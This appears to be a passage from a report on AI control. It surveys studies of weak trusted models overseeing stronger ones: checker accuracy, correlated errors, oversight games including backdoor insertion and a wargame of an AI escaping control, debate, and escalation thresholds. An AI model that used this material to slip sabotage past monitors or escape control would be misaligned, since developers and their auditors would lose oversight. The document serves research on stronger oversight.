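The developer could also keep a weaker untrusted model, whose errors are easier to catch. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter answers by two Gemma 2 models on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Before filtering, the 27-billion-parameter model's pass rate was 10.3 points higher than the 9-billion-parameter model's. Among the answers that GPT-4o accepted, the difference was only 2.5 points. However, GPT-4o was stronger than both Gemma models, whereas a trusted model is weaker than the model it checks.

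### What a stronger checker adds

Zhou and colleagues compared checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of right answers accepted. Across all problems, balanced accuracy rose roughly in line with the checker's own pass rate, but the relationship depended on how hard the problems were.

The correlation between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to judge answers was strongest on medium problems, which the 15 models solved in 40 to 50 percent of attempts. There it was above 0.9. On hard problems, which they solved in 10 to 30 percent of attempts, better solvers were not much better judges. Their balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65 percent in mathematics and hardly rose in the other subjects. On one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60 percent and Qwen2.5-72B about 40 percent, yet they were almost equally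 good at judging answers.

On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points. Testing how many tasks the trusted model can solve would not reveal that difference.

A correlation above 0.9 means that the results lie close to a line, but the line need not be steep. On medium mathematics problems, a checker that solved about 50 percent had a balanced accuracy of around 70 percent, and one that solved about 80 percent had a balanced accuracy of around 75 percent. If misses and false alarms were equally common, d would be about 1.05 for the first checker and 1.35 for the second. The shop example assumed that d rises much more, from 1 to 2, when the trusted model solves 75 percent of tasks instead of 50 percent. It may therefore overstate how much safety a developer gains from a stronger trusted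 model.

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as filters. They measured how much the share of right answers rose when they kept only the answers a checker accepted. GPT-4o's advantage shrank when the model writing the answers was strong and when problems were very easy or very hard. In those conditions neither checker helped much, raising the share by about 10 percentage points at most.

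On hard problems, neither GPT-4o nor Qwen2.5-7B could judge the answers well. When strong models wrote the answers, both checkers missed many of the errors. In language reasoning, both caught fewer than half of the strongest model's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o still did slightly better overall because it accepted more correct answers. A developer using a strong untrusted model may therefore gain little by switching to a somewhat stronger trusted model.

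The result on easy problems applies less well to AI control. If the model writing the answers is right 97 percent of the time, even a perfect checker can raise the share of right answers by only 3 percentage points, so a large difference in how well checkers detect errors would barely affect that share. In AI control, an untrusted model can sabotage easy tasks as well as hard ones, so the difference in detection would matter on easy tasks too.

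### Newer checkers differ mostly in strictness

Kong, Wu and colleagues (*AdvancedMathBench*, 2026) tested how well 11 newer models could check 888 mathematical proofs that models had written and experts had marked. The study did not compare proofs by stronger and weaker models, so it can only test the effect of the checker's strength. The proofs were harder to judge than usual because the researchers favoured plausible ones on which an automatic checker had given inconsistent verdicts.

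The table shows six of the models. The first column of figures gives each model's score for writing its own proofs for undergraduate problems. The separation d is calculated from the other two columns with the equal-width formula.

| Checker | Score at writing proofs | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 73% | 21% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 38% | 4% | 1.5 |
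| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 71% | 22% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 65% | 33% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 49% | 6% | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 39% | 5% | 1.4 |

GPT-5.5 caught nearly twice as many invalid proofs as gpt-oss-120b, but it also rejected more than four times as many valid ones. The two models' separations are almost the same, although GPT-5.5 is three times as good at writing proofs, so on this calculation most of GPT-5.5's extra detection comes from a stricter threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, every model in the table except GPT-5.2 would catch between 23 and 30 percent of invalid proofs. These estimates depend on the equal-width assumption, which may not hold here.

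Kong and colleagues also compared proof writing with proof checking on 31 problems that appeared in both tests. Skill at writing proofs correlated strongly with rejecting invalid proofs for sound reasons (0.784), but only weakly with a combined score that also counts valid proofs (0.214). Models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more valid ones.

Strictness could also explain some of the link between ability and balanced accuracy in the older study. A checker with a separation of 1.4 can reach a balanced accuracy of 76 percent at the best threshold, but gpt-oss-120b reached only 67 percent because it accepted so many answers. If weaker checkers are generally more lenient, a developer could recover part of the difference without a stronger model by adjusting the threshold.

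The cause of a false alarm also matters when the trusted model edits answers. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. Filling in an unnecessary step does little harm, but replacing 1/3 with 1/5 makes a correct answer wrong. A stronger trusted model might therefore do less damage with each false alarm, even if it raises more of them.

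### Checkers from the same model family

Author strength may not be the only cause of the fall from 68 to 17 percent. The checker and the stronger author were both Qwen models, while the weaker author was a Llama model. A checker may be more likely to accept an error it would make itself. This matters for AI control because a developer's most convenient trusted model is often an older or smaller version of its untrusted one.

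Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied how well models check answers, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. Models that were better at solving problems missed more errors when checking their own answers or those of models in the same family, but slightly fewer when checking answers from other families. Training for reasoning widened this difference in the two Qwen generations the researchers examined.

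Author strength may account for some of the contrast. The best solvers came mainly from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, so other models in those families were strong authors, while models in the remaining families were weaker on average. Lu and colleagues also measured the similarity of two models' solutions by converting the text into numerical vectors and comparing them. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from authors whose solutions resembled their own, even when the two models came from different families. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 could therefore be poor checkers of each other's answers, although the study counts them as separate families.

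*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a simple way for this to happen. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it arrives at the same answer itself. The judges in that study overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family. Each judge was the most accurate model in its group, so the study does not cover a weak model checking a stronger related model.

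Newer work suggests that choosing a checker from another provider may not be enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined how often judges make the same mistakes when picking the better of two responses. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider, and more accurate judges did not necessarily make more independent errors. The paper compared judges with each other, not a checker with the model whose answer it checks, but its results suggest that models from different companies can have similar blind spots.

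*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found less overlap among the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 when they checked whether AI agents had met written criteria. On average, the three models' errors overlapped by 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. Whether that is low depends on how often the models err. If overlap means the share of two checkers' combined errors that both make, two checkers that each err independently in 30 percent of cases would have an overlap of about 18 percent.

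The provider's name is therefore a poor guide to whether a trusted model will miss the same errors as the untrusted model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating error estimates for each pair of judge and author on cases with known answers. For the shop, that means testing each candidate trusted model on known faults in code the untrusted model wrote, and repeating the test after every upgrade.

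## Four oversight games with a growing capability gap

The models in the previous section made their errors by accident. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied models with opposing goals. They set up four games in which one model oversees another that tries to get past it, and measured how the overseer's chance of winning depends on the strength of both. The researchers told each model which side to play, so the games test ability, not whether a model would choose to work against its developer.

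### Elo ratings for each role

The games use the Elo formula, so an overseer x points behind its opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(x/400)). An overseer 400 points behind wins about 1 game in 11. Every further 400 points divides its odds of winning by ten, so an overseer 800 points behind wins 1 game in 101.

A model may be better at overseeing than at getting past an overseer, so it has two ratings in each game, one for each role. Engels and colleagues had the models play one another in nearly every pairing and found the ratings that best fitted the results. To measure general capability, they used a separate rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for which of two models' answers they prefer. The 14 models they list range from Llama 3.2 3B, rated 1103 on Chatbot Arena, to a version of ChatGPT-4o, rated 1377, and all are from 2025 or earlier.

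### Slopes and plateaus

The next step is to predict a model's game rating from its Arena rating. Engels and colleagues use a line with three straight pieces. At the bottom is a plateau, where models are too weak to play the game properly and a slightly better one plays just as badly. In the middle, the game rating rises steadily with general capability. At the top is another plateau, where models already play as well as the game allows. If the rising piece runs from an Arena rating of A₁ to one of A₂, a model with Arena rating A has

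game rating = c + m × (A′ − A₁),

where c is the height of the lower plateau, m is the slope, and A′ is A itself, or the nearer of A₁ and A₂ if A lies outside them. Each role in each game has its own line. Some lines have only one plateau or none, because the tested models did not reach that far.

The slope determines how much a developer gains from a stronger overseer. Suppose a developer replaces an overseer that wins 9 percent of games with a model whose Arena rating is 200 points higher. If the slope is 1, the new overseer gains 200 game points and wins 24 percent of games. If the slope is 0.5, it gains 100 points and wins 15 percent. If both overseers are on the same plateau, the new one still wins only 9 percent.

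Developers often upgrade the untrusted model at the same time. If both models gain 200 Arena points, the capability gap stays the same, but the overseer's position relative to its opponent changes by 200 times the difference between the two slopes. If the slope is 1 for overseers and 0.5 for overseen models, the overseer gains 100 game points on its opponent, and if the slopes are reversed, it loses 100. The detection rate can therefore change even when the capability gap stays constant.

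Engels and colleagues first tested the three-piece line on a version of Nim in which two players take turns counting upwards, saying one to four numbers per turn, and the player who says 21 wins. The ratings showed both plateaus with a slope between them. Among the strongest models, those that went first had higher ratings than those that went second, because the first player can always win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21.

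Nim is a solved game, so it must have an upper plateau. Nobody knows the perfect way to oversee an AI agent, and the Nim test can't show where the plateau for that task would be. The test does show that a task can favour one side so strongly that more capability does not help the other.

### The four games

In Mafia, five villagers act as overseers and one player is secretly the Mafia. The Mafia removes a player each night, and each day the remaining players talk and vote somebody out. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia. Models with higher Arena ratings played both roles better, but performance improved more steeply with rating for villagers.

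In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer, acting as judge, decides which answer is right. The 80 questions came from four datasets, and when a question came with an article, the judge could not read it. Stronger judges did better. The debaters' ratings did not rise with general capability, so stronger debaters did not offset the gains from a stronger judge.

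Part of that gain may come from the judge's knowledge rather than its skill at judging arguments. Some of the questions test common misconceptions or general knowledge, and a stronger judge is more likely to know the answers before the debate starts.

In Backdoor Code, the overseen model has to alter a working Python program so that it fails on one particular input and still passes the other tests. The overseer reads the result and says whether it contains a backdoor. The overseer also wins if the overseen model fails to produce a working backdoor. Overseers had higher ratings than overseen models across the tested range, but the overseen models' slope was steeper.

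The slope was steeper because stronger models produced more working backdoors. Engels and colleagues found that a working backdoor was no more likely to go undetected if a stronger model had written it. In the previous section, by contrast, checkers missed more honest errors when the author was stronger. The two results are hard to compare because the range of models here was narrow.

Wargames takes place at a fictional company that is close to building a very capable AI system. One model plays the system, which tries to escape the company's control, and another plays the monitor, which tries to stop it. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates the story and decides who wins. The monitors' ratings rose more steeply than the systems' ratings, and the systems' ratings fitted their line less well. A stronger monitor might do better partly by writing plans that sound more convincing to the narrator.

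All four games test whether an overseer can recognise or stop bad behaviour, not whether it could repair a program or write its own, so they provide little evidence about usefulness. Backdoor Code also has no penalty for false alarms, so an overseer that called every program suspicious would always win. Under trusted monitoring, that overseer would use up the audit budget on good code.

Engels and colleagues suggest looking for games in which the overseer starts with an advantage and has the steeper slope. A developer can sometimes arrange this by changing the task instead of the trusted model, for example by requiring the untrusted model to submit small changes that are easy to read.

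### Nested oversight

A weak trusted model may have little chance of successfully overseeing a much stronger untrusted one. In nested oversight, it instead oversees a model that is only slightly stronger. If it succeeds, the developer treats that model as trusted and has it oversee a stronger one. The developer repeats this until the model being overseen is the one they want to use.

Each extra step makes the individual games easier, but the overseer has to win all of them. Suppose both slopes are 1, and let L be the overseer's lead in game points over an opponent with the same Arena rating. If a chain covers a capability gap of Δ in n equal steps, each opponent is Δ/n points stronger than its overseer, whose lead is therefore L − Δ/n. The chance that every step succeeds is

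P(n) = [1 + 10^((Δ/n − L)/400)]^(−n).

The table gives the results for three invented cases.

| Number of steps | No lead, 400-point gap | 400-point lead, 400-point gap | 400-point lead, 800-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 25% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 33% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 44% | 31% |

Without a lead, even an overseer facing an equally capable model wins only half the time, so every additional step makes failure more likely. With a lead of 400 points, two steps work best for the smaller gap and four for the larger one. As the lead becomes very large, the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln(10) / 400, or about one step for every 174 points of the gap. The exact number matters little then, because the overseer wins nearly every game.

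Unequal slopes make some steps easier than others. If the overseers' slope is steeper, as in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, their lead grows towards the top of the chain, where both models are more capable. The best number of steps then increases with the gap. If the overseen models' slope is steeper, as in Backdoor Code, the lead shrinks and eventually becomes a deficit. In that game, Engels and colleagues found that two steps were best for a limited range of gaps and a single step was best for larger ones.

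Nested oversight could let a developer use a stronger checker than the one they would trust at the outset. The first trusted model may be too weak to scheme, but the developer would trust later ones only because an earlier model found nothing wrong with them. The calculation also assumes that a model that loses the game can safely become the next overseer. Catching a model misbehaving does not make it trustworthy, so the developer would still have to retrain or replace it, and the games do not test whether that works.

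### Success rates at a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues estimate that, with the best number of steps for each game, nested oversight across a 400-point Arena gap would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. The rates fall as the gap widens, and in a summary of their work they put the chance of success close to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

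The 51.7 percent for debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In the other three games, players who act at random almost never win. Debate's higher score is therefore not evidence that it is about five times as safe as checking code.

The researchers did not observe any of these rates. The strongest and weakest models they list are only 274 Arena points apart, so no pair of models had a gap of 400. They extended the fitted lines beyond the tested range and assumed no plateau there. They also ran only single games and calculated the results of longer chains by multiplying, which is valid only if the steps are independent. The steps would not be independent if an overseer missed something in one model and that model then made the same mistake as the next overseer, which might happen.

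A straight line could be badly wrong for Backdoor Code. As an invented example, suppose a weak model produces a working backdoor in 20 percent of its attempts and a stronger model in 80 percent, and an overseer detects half of the working backdoors from either. The overseer wins 90 percent of games against the weak model and 60 percent against the strong one, a fall of about 311 Elo points. If the line continued, another improvement of the same size would cut the overseer's win rate to 20 percent. But even a model whose backdoors all worked would get only half of them past the overseer, so the overseer's win rate could not fall below 50 percent unless the backdoors also became harder to detect.

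The estimates could also be too optimistic, because models stronger than those tested might write backdoors that are harder to detect, and the lines don't account for that. The four rates are best read as an illustration of how quickly small disadvantages can accumulate. They are too uncertain for a developer to use in deciding how large a capability gap is acceptable.

### Does oversight skill follow general capability?

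An Arena rating measures how much people like a model's answers in conversation. Engels and colleagues use it to measure general intelligence and describe it as reasonably reliable but imperfect. Developers can raise a model's rating by tuning its style to voters' preferences, without making the model better at spotting a flaw in code. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes a similar simplification in its theory, where the accuracy of both judges and advisers rises with a single capability number.

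The results were much less orderly in a simplified version of Mafia. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, ran 14,000 games with ten models. Each game comes down to three players: a mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager who must decide which of them to believe. Grok 3 Mini, a small and inexpensive model, was the best villager, at 85.7 percent accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the leading models at the time, scored 50.6 percent, which was no better than chance and worse than two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A developer who chose a villager by general capability could easily have picked the worst one.

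Costa and Vicente also use a different formula from Elo. If p is the mafioso's chance of winning, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d),

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d the detective's skill at passing on what it knows, and v the villager's sensitivity to the difference. On combinations of models that the researchers had held back from the fitting, the formula's prediction error was 76.6 percent lower than that of a constant guess of 50 percent.

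A more sensitive villager can help or hurt in this game, depending on the evidence it receives, whereas under the Elo formula a better overseer always wins more often. If m − d is −1, raising v from 1 to 2 lowers the mafioso's chance of winning from 27 to 12 percent. If m − d is +1, the same change raises it from 73 to 88 percent, because the villager responds more strongly to the more persuasive player, who is lying. This game's formula fitted worst where the mafioso was very likely to win, so the second result is less certain. Still, a trusted model that reads the untrusted model's explanations could have the same problem, and a developer might gain more from giving it better evidence than from making it more responsive.

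Evidence from other games of this kind is also mixed. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports earlier findings that models built for reasoning often excel at deceiving others but are worse at detecting deception. In Mafia, however, Engels and colleagues found that detection improved faster than deception.

The value of a stronger checker also varies with the kind of question. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well a second model could help identify another model's wrong answers on three benchmarks. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, the stronger the second model was relative to the first, the better it tended to separate right answers from wrong ones (a correlation of 0.63). MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, showed no significant trend.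 The best results on MMLU came from pairs of similar size from different model families. The errors in this study were not deliberate, but the results give another reason to doubt that one slope could describe oversight in general.

### Debate with newer models

Two studies from 2026 examine whether weaker judges benefit from debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for its own answer. In their version of debate, a second copy of the stronger model first reads the answer and says whether it agrees. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong answers.

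Debate improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. The capability gap did not explain which pairs benefited. Debate helped when Qwen3.5-35B, which solved 65 percent of the programming problems, judged Qwen3.5-122B, which solved 74 percent. It did not help the gpt-oss pair, although the gap was almost the same, with the larger model solving 68 percent and the smaller one 59 percent.

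Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairs where debate did not help. The critics solved more problems than the judges but were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked much less once a critic joined. Because they tested only five pairs, the researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis. They also found that a single critique gave most of the benefit, so a developer could leave out the later rounds.

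In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Initial accuracy was low partly because the study aimed for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic.

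With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79 percent, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their unaided accuracy was nearly the same, so a developer could not have used it to predict which model debate would help. Most of the other AI judges gained little or nothing. Carro and colleagues relied on public leaderboards to show that the debater was stronger than its judges, and they describe that measure as limited.

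## A cheap checker backed by an expensive one

In most of the games and debates above, the weaker model's verdict was final. Under trusted monitoring, a trusted model that can't judge an output can still help by passing it to an engineer. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out when a system should act on the score of a cheap checker (the "weak verifier") and when it should use an expensive but reliable one (the "strong verifier"). They aim to get correct answers from language models, and none of their models made errors on purpose. In AI control, the weak verifier would be the trusted model and the strong verifier would be a human auditor.

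### Accept, reject or escalate

The weak verifier gives each output a score W between 0 and 1. A high score means the output is probably good, the opposite of a suspicion score. The system accepts the output, rejects it, or sends it to the strong verifier, whose verdict Kiyani and colleagues treat as correct.

They measure three quantities. Wrong acceptances are the share of bad outputs that the system accepts without a strong check. Wrong rejections are the share of good outputs that it rejects without a strong check. The last is the share of all outputs that it sends to the strong verifier. The cost of a policy is

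share sent + λ1 × wrong acceptances + λ2 × wrong rejections,

where λ1 and λ2 set how much the developer minds each kind of error.

Suppose W is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80 percent of outputs with a score of 0.8 are good. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the optimal policy then needs only two thresholds. The system rejects outputs that score below the lower threshold, accepts those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the strong verifier. If α0 is the share of outputs that are bad and α1 the share that are good, the lower threshold is α1/λ2 and the upper one is 1 − α0/λ1. If the lower threshold is above the upper one, the optimal policy never uses the strong verifier.

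The lowest possible cost per output is

E[min{1, (λ1/α0)(1 − W), (λ2/α1)W}],

where E is the average over all outputs. The three terms are the costs of a strong check, of accepting and of rejecting, and the system picks the smallest for each output. An accepted output is bad with probability 1 − W, and a rejected one is good with probability W. The ratio λ1/α0 is the harm from accepting one bad output, measured in strong checks. If that harm equals 200 checks, the upper threshold is 0.995, so the developer should not accept an output unchecked if its chance of being bad is above 0.5 percent.

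Trusted monitoring, as described so far, has only the upper threshold. Adding a lower threshold lets the developer discard the most suspicious outputs unread and use the trusted model's own attempt instead. The two-threshold policy therefore combines trusted monitoring with defer-to-trusted.

### Calibration and sharpness

Suppose half of all outputs are bad and λ1 and λ2 are both 2. Each wrong decision then counts as much as 2 / 0.5 = 4 strong checks, and the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.75.

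Suppose a wrong decision costs 4 and using the strong verifier costs 1. One calibrated checker gives scores of 0.1 and 0.9 equally often. Accepting an output scored 0.9 or rejecting one scored 0.1 costs 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 on average, so the system never uses the strong verifier. Another calibrated checker gives scores of 0.4 and 0.6 equally often. Acting on either score would cost 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 on average, so the system sends every output to the strong verifier at a cost of 1.

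The two checkers are equally well calibrated, but the first is sharper because its scores lie closer to 0 or 1. A checker that gave every output a score of 0.5 would also be calibrated here, but it would be useless.

A checker can also be sharp without being calibrated. If it gives scores of 0.1 and 0.9 but is right only 60 percent of the time, a developer who believes the scores will skip every strong check. This leads to a cost of 1.6 per output, more than the cost of checking everything. With enough labelled cases, the developer could discover that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a true probability of 0.6 and correct for it, which lowers the cost to 1. Correcting the scores cannot lower it to 0.4, because that requires a checker that is better at telling good outputs from bad ones.

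Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, found a similar difference in real models. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Mistral-7B predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The probabilities the models gave their verdicts were overconfident, and Mistral's were the worst. The researchers then ran each judge several times, using examples of a different simulated annotator's preferences each time, and averaged the results. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to between 6 and 10 percentage points, with GPT-4's gap the largest. But GPT-4 was still better at giving its correct verdicts higher confidence than its wrong ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.72, compared with 0.63 for each of the weaker judges.

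In an experiment by Jung and colleagues, the weaker judges left more cases for someone else to decide. The target was 80 percent agreement with people, and judges could abstain when unsure. A chain of judges that included GPT-4 met the target while judging 78 percent of cases, and a chain without GPT-4 met it while judging 68 percent. If humans judged the rest, they would have about 40 percent more work with the weaker chain. These models are now old, but the same trade-off would apply to a trusted model with a flexible audit budget.

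### Setting thresholds during use

Verifier scores are rarely calibrated in practice, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds during use. The developer chooses a target α for wrong acceptances and a target β for wrong rejections. Outputs that score between the thresholds always go to the strong verifier. For the rest, the algorithm usually accepts or rejects based on the weak verifier's score, but with a small probability q it sends the output to the strong verifier too.

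Without these random checks, a bad threshold could go uncorrected indefinitely. If the system accepted almost everything, the strong verifier would check almost nothing, and the developer would have no evidence that anything was wrong. OpenAI's random sample of unflagged traffic, described earlier, gives its developers the same kind of evidence.

The algorithm moves the upper threshold whenever a strong check reveals a bad output. If the output scored above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − α)/q, where η is a step size that the developer chooses. If it scored between the two thresholds, the upper one falls by ηα. Dividing by q makes each randomly checked output also count for similar outputs that were not checked. With α = 0.05, the upward step before this division is 19 times the downward one, so the threshold tends to settle where 5 percent of bad outputs score above it. Good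 outputs move the lower threshold in a corresponding way.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of outputs and any weak verifier, however poor its scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, wrong acceptances stay below α + Δ, where

Δ = (1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq).

Here N is the number of bad outputs so far, and q is the lowest probability of a random check. The same formula applies to wrong rejections, with N as the number of good outputs. The guarantee doesn't limit the number of strong checks, so a developer whose weak verifier is poor can meet the targets only by running more strong checks.

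### Results on Sudoku and mathematics

In the Sudoku experiment, GPT-4o-mini filled in four-by-four puzzles one digit at a time, DeepSeek-Chat scored each move, and a program with access to the solution served as the strong verifier. The table shows some of the results.

| Target for both error rates | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap checker only | 33.6% | 0 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
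| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With a 1 percent target, the system got 90 percent of the improvement that strong checks can bring with 54 percent of the checks.

The savings were smaller on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The system solved 60 percent of them with 2 strong checks per problem. When it sent every solution to the strong verifier, it solved 63.5 percent with 2.8 checks per problem. DeepSeek-Chat was worse at separating right solutions from wrong ones on these problems, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.74, compared with 0.88 on easy ones. These values correspond to a separation d of about 0.9 and 1.7 in the shop calculation.

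Kiyani and colleagues measure sharpness as the average distance of scores from 0.5, which can be at most 0.5. It was 0.47 on the easy problems and 0.36 on the hardest. This measure can mislead when bad outputs are rare. If 99 percent of outputs are good, a checker that gives every output a score of 0.99 is calibrated and has an average distance of 0.49, but its scores don't distinguish good outputs from bad ones. A developer comparing trusted models should therefore look at how well each one separates good outputs from bad ones, rather than how far its scores are from 0.5.

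These experiments differ from AI control in two ways. The cheap checker was probably stronger than the model it checked, GPT-4o-mini, which is small. The strong verifier also had the correct answers, which a human auditor reading unfamiliar code would not have.

### Similar accuracy, different escalation rates

A newer study, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), tests how many decisions different cheap judges can take over from the same expensive one. JEV is a commercial model that returns a verdict and probabilities but no text. It picked the better of two answers, and if its confidence fell below a threshold, GPT-6 Astra decided instead. The researchers then replaced JEV with seven other judges in turn. They chose each threshold on 96 labelled pairs so that the combination would score no more than two points below GPT-6 Astra alone.

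Three of the judges were about equally accurate on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows the results of backing each of them with GPT-6, on the pairs that were not used to set the thresholds.

| First judge | Accuracy alone | Share sent to GPT-6 | Accuracy lost against GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 78.6% | 65% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 77.4% | 80% | 0.4 points |
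| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 20% | 4.4 points |

Gemini 3 Flash was often confident when it was wrong, and the threshold that looked acceptable on the 96 pairs let too many of its errors through. Qwen3.5 needed a very strict threshold. A developer who chose a trusted model by accuracy alone would have missed these differences. However, Li and colleagues made the comparison after they knew the main results.

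They also ran JEV and GPT-6 live on two new sets of questions, where JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. With thresholds set on 100 labelled pairs from each set, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy, but GPT-6 had to judge 74 percent of the pairs. A looser threshold would have reduced that to 60 percent and lowered accuracy by half a point. An even looser one would have lowered accuracy by 3 points, at 44 percent of the cost of using GPT-6 alone. A weak first judge can therefore either raise costs or lower accuracy, depending on whether the developer lets it send more pairs to the stronger judge.

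Escalation can't correct an error that the first judge makes confidently, because the second judge never sees it. Among pairs where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 1.5 percent when the better answer was the more elaborately written one, and on 7.9 percent when the worse answer was. Some errors also survive escalation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that such combinations often matched the best single judge at less than half its cost but rarely beat it by much, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. A human auditor may share fewer of a trusted model's mistakes, but neither study tested that.

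### Free signals and external checkers

The check that needs the least computation uses information the working model already produces. A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment it writes, and a very low probability can be a sign of an error. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared this signal with the scores of a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to check steps in mathematical reasoning. The paper used both to monitor Mistral-7B as it worked through MATH problems.

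At a target false-alarm rate of about 30 percent, monitors using the separate checker caught more than 90 percent of wrong solutions, while those using the free signal caught about 50 percent. Flagging solutions at random would have caught 30 percent. In the terms of the shop example, d was roughly 0.5 for the free signal and at least 1.8 for the separate checker.

The free signal is even less suitable for AI control than this comparison suggests, because it measures the untrusted model's own uncertainty. A model that inserts a fault on purpose may not be uncertain about what it is writing.

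A small model can be a good external checker. Schirmer and colleagues also monitored for harmful text. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same kind of data detected nearly all of it, while Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, detected less than 80 percent on another dataset. The datasets differ, so the comparison is loose, but specialised training may make a trusted monitor better at detection without making it more capable in general.

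### A fixed audit budget

In the cost formula, every strong check costs the same, however many the system orders. But the shop's engineers can read only 50 changes a week. A fixed limit like this has the same effect as a higher cost per check, because it moves the two thresholds closer together until the engineers can check every output between them. The developer then has to act on the trusted model's score alone for the outputs that are no longer between the thresholds.

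A lower threshold can stop more bad changes with the same audit budget if the trusted model writes decent replacements. At a 10 percent false-alarm rate, the shop's stronger trusted model flags 107 changes a week. The engineers can read 50 of them and replace the other 57 with the trusted model's own attempts. The shop then stops 76 percent of bad changes, up from 62 percent when it flags only what the engineers can read, but loses about 8 completed tasks a week. With the weaker trusted model, the same approach raises the share from 25 to 39 percent but loses about 20 tasks a week, because that model's replacements fail more often. With a fixed audit budget, a stronger trusted model therefore helps both by ranking outputs better and by reducing the number of tasks lost when flagged changes are replaced unread.

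According to the theorem, the engineers should read the less suspicious of the flagged changes and discard the most suspicious ones unread. That policy suits a setting where only correct answers matter. In AI control, the most suspicious outputs are the best evidence of whether the untrusted model is sabotaging its work, so a developer has a reason to have people read some of them.

### Guarantees when bad outputs are rare

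The slack term Δ depends on the number of bad outputs, and the shop has only 10 a week. Suppose it checks a random 5 percent of accepted changes and sets η and δ to 0.05. After a year, with 520 bad changes, Δ is about 0.75. With a target of 5 percent, the guarantee therefore only limits wrong acceptances to 80 percent of the bad changes. Reducing Δ to 0.05 would take about 74,000 bad changes, or more than 140 years. For wrong rejections, Δ falls to about 0.06 within the first year, because there are many more good changes than bad ones.

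This is a worst-case bound, and the actual error rate could be much closer to the target. In the MATH experiments, final error rates were within about one percentage point of a 5 percent target. But 8 to 52 percent of the solutions there were wrong, so the algorithm had many more errors to learn from.

The random checks also take a lot of work. In the shop, they would take up nearly all of the engineers' 50 readings. If 4 bad changes a week went into use, the checks would find one about every five weeks.

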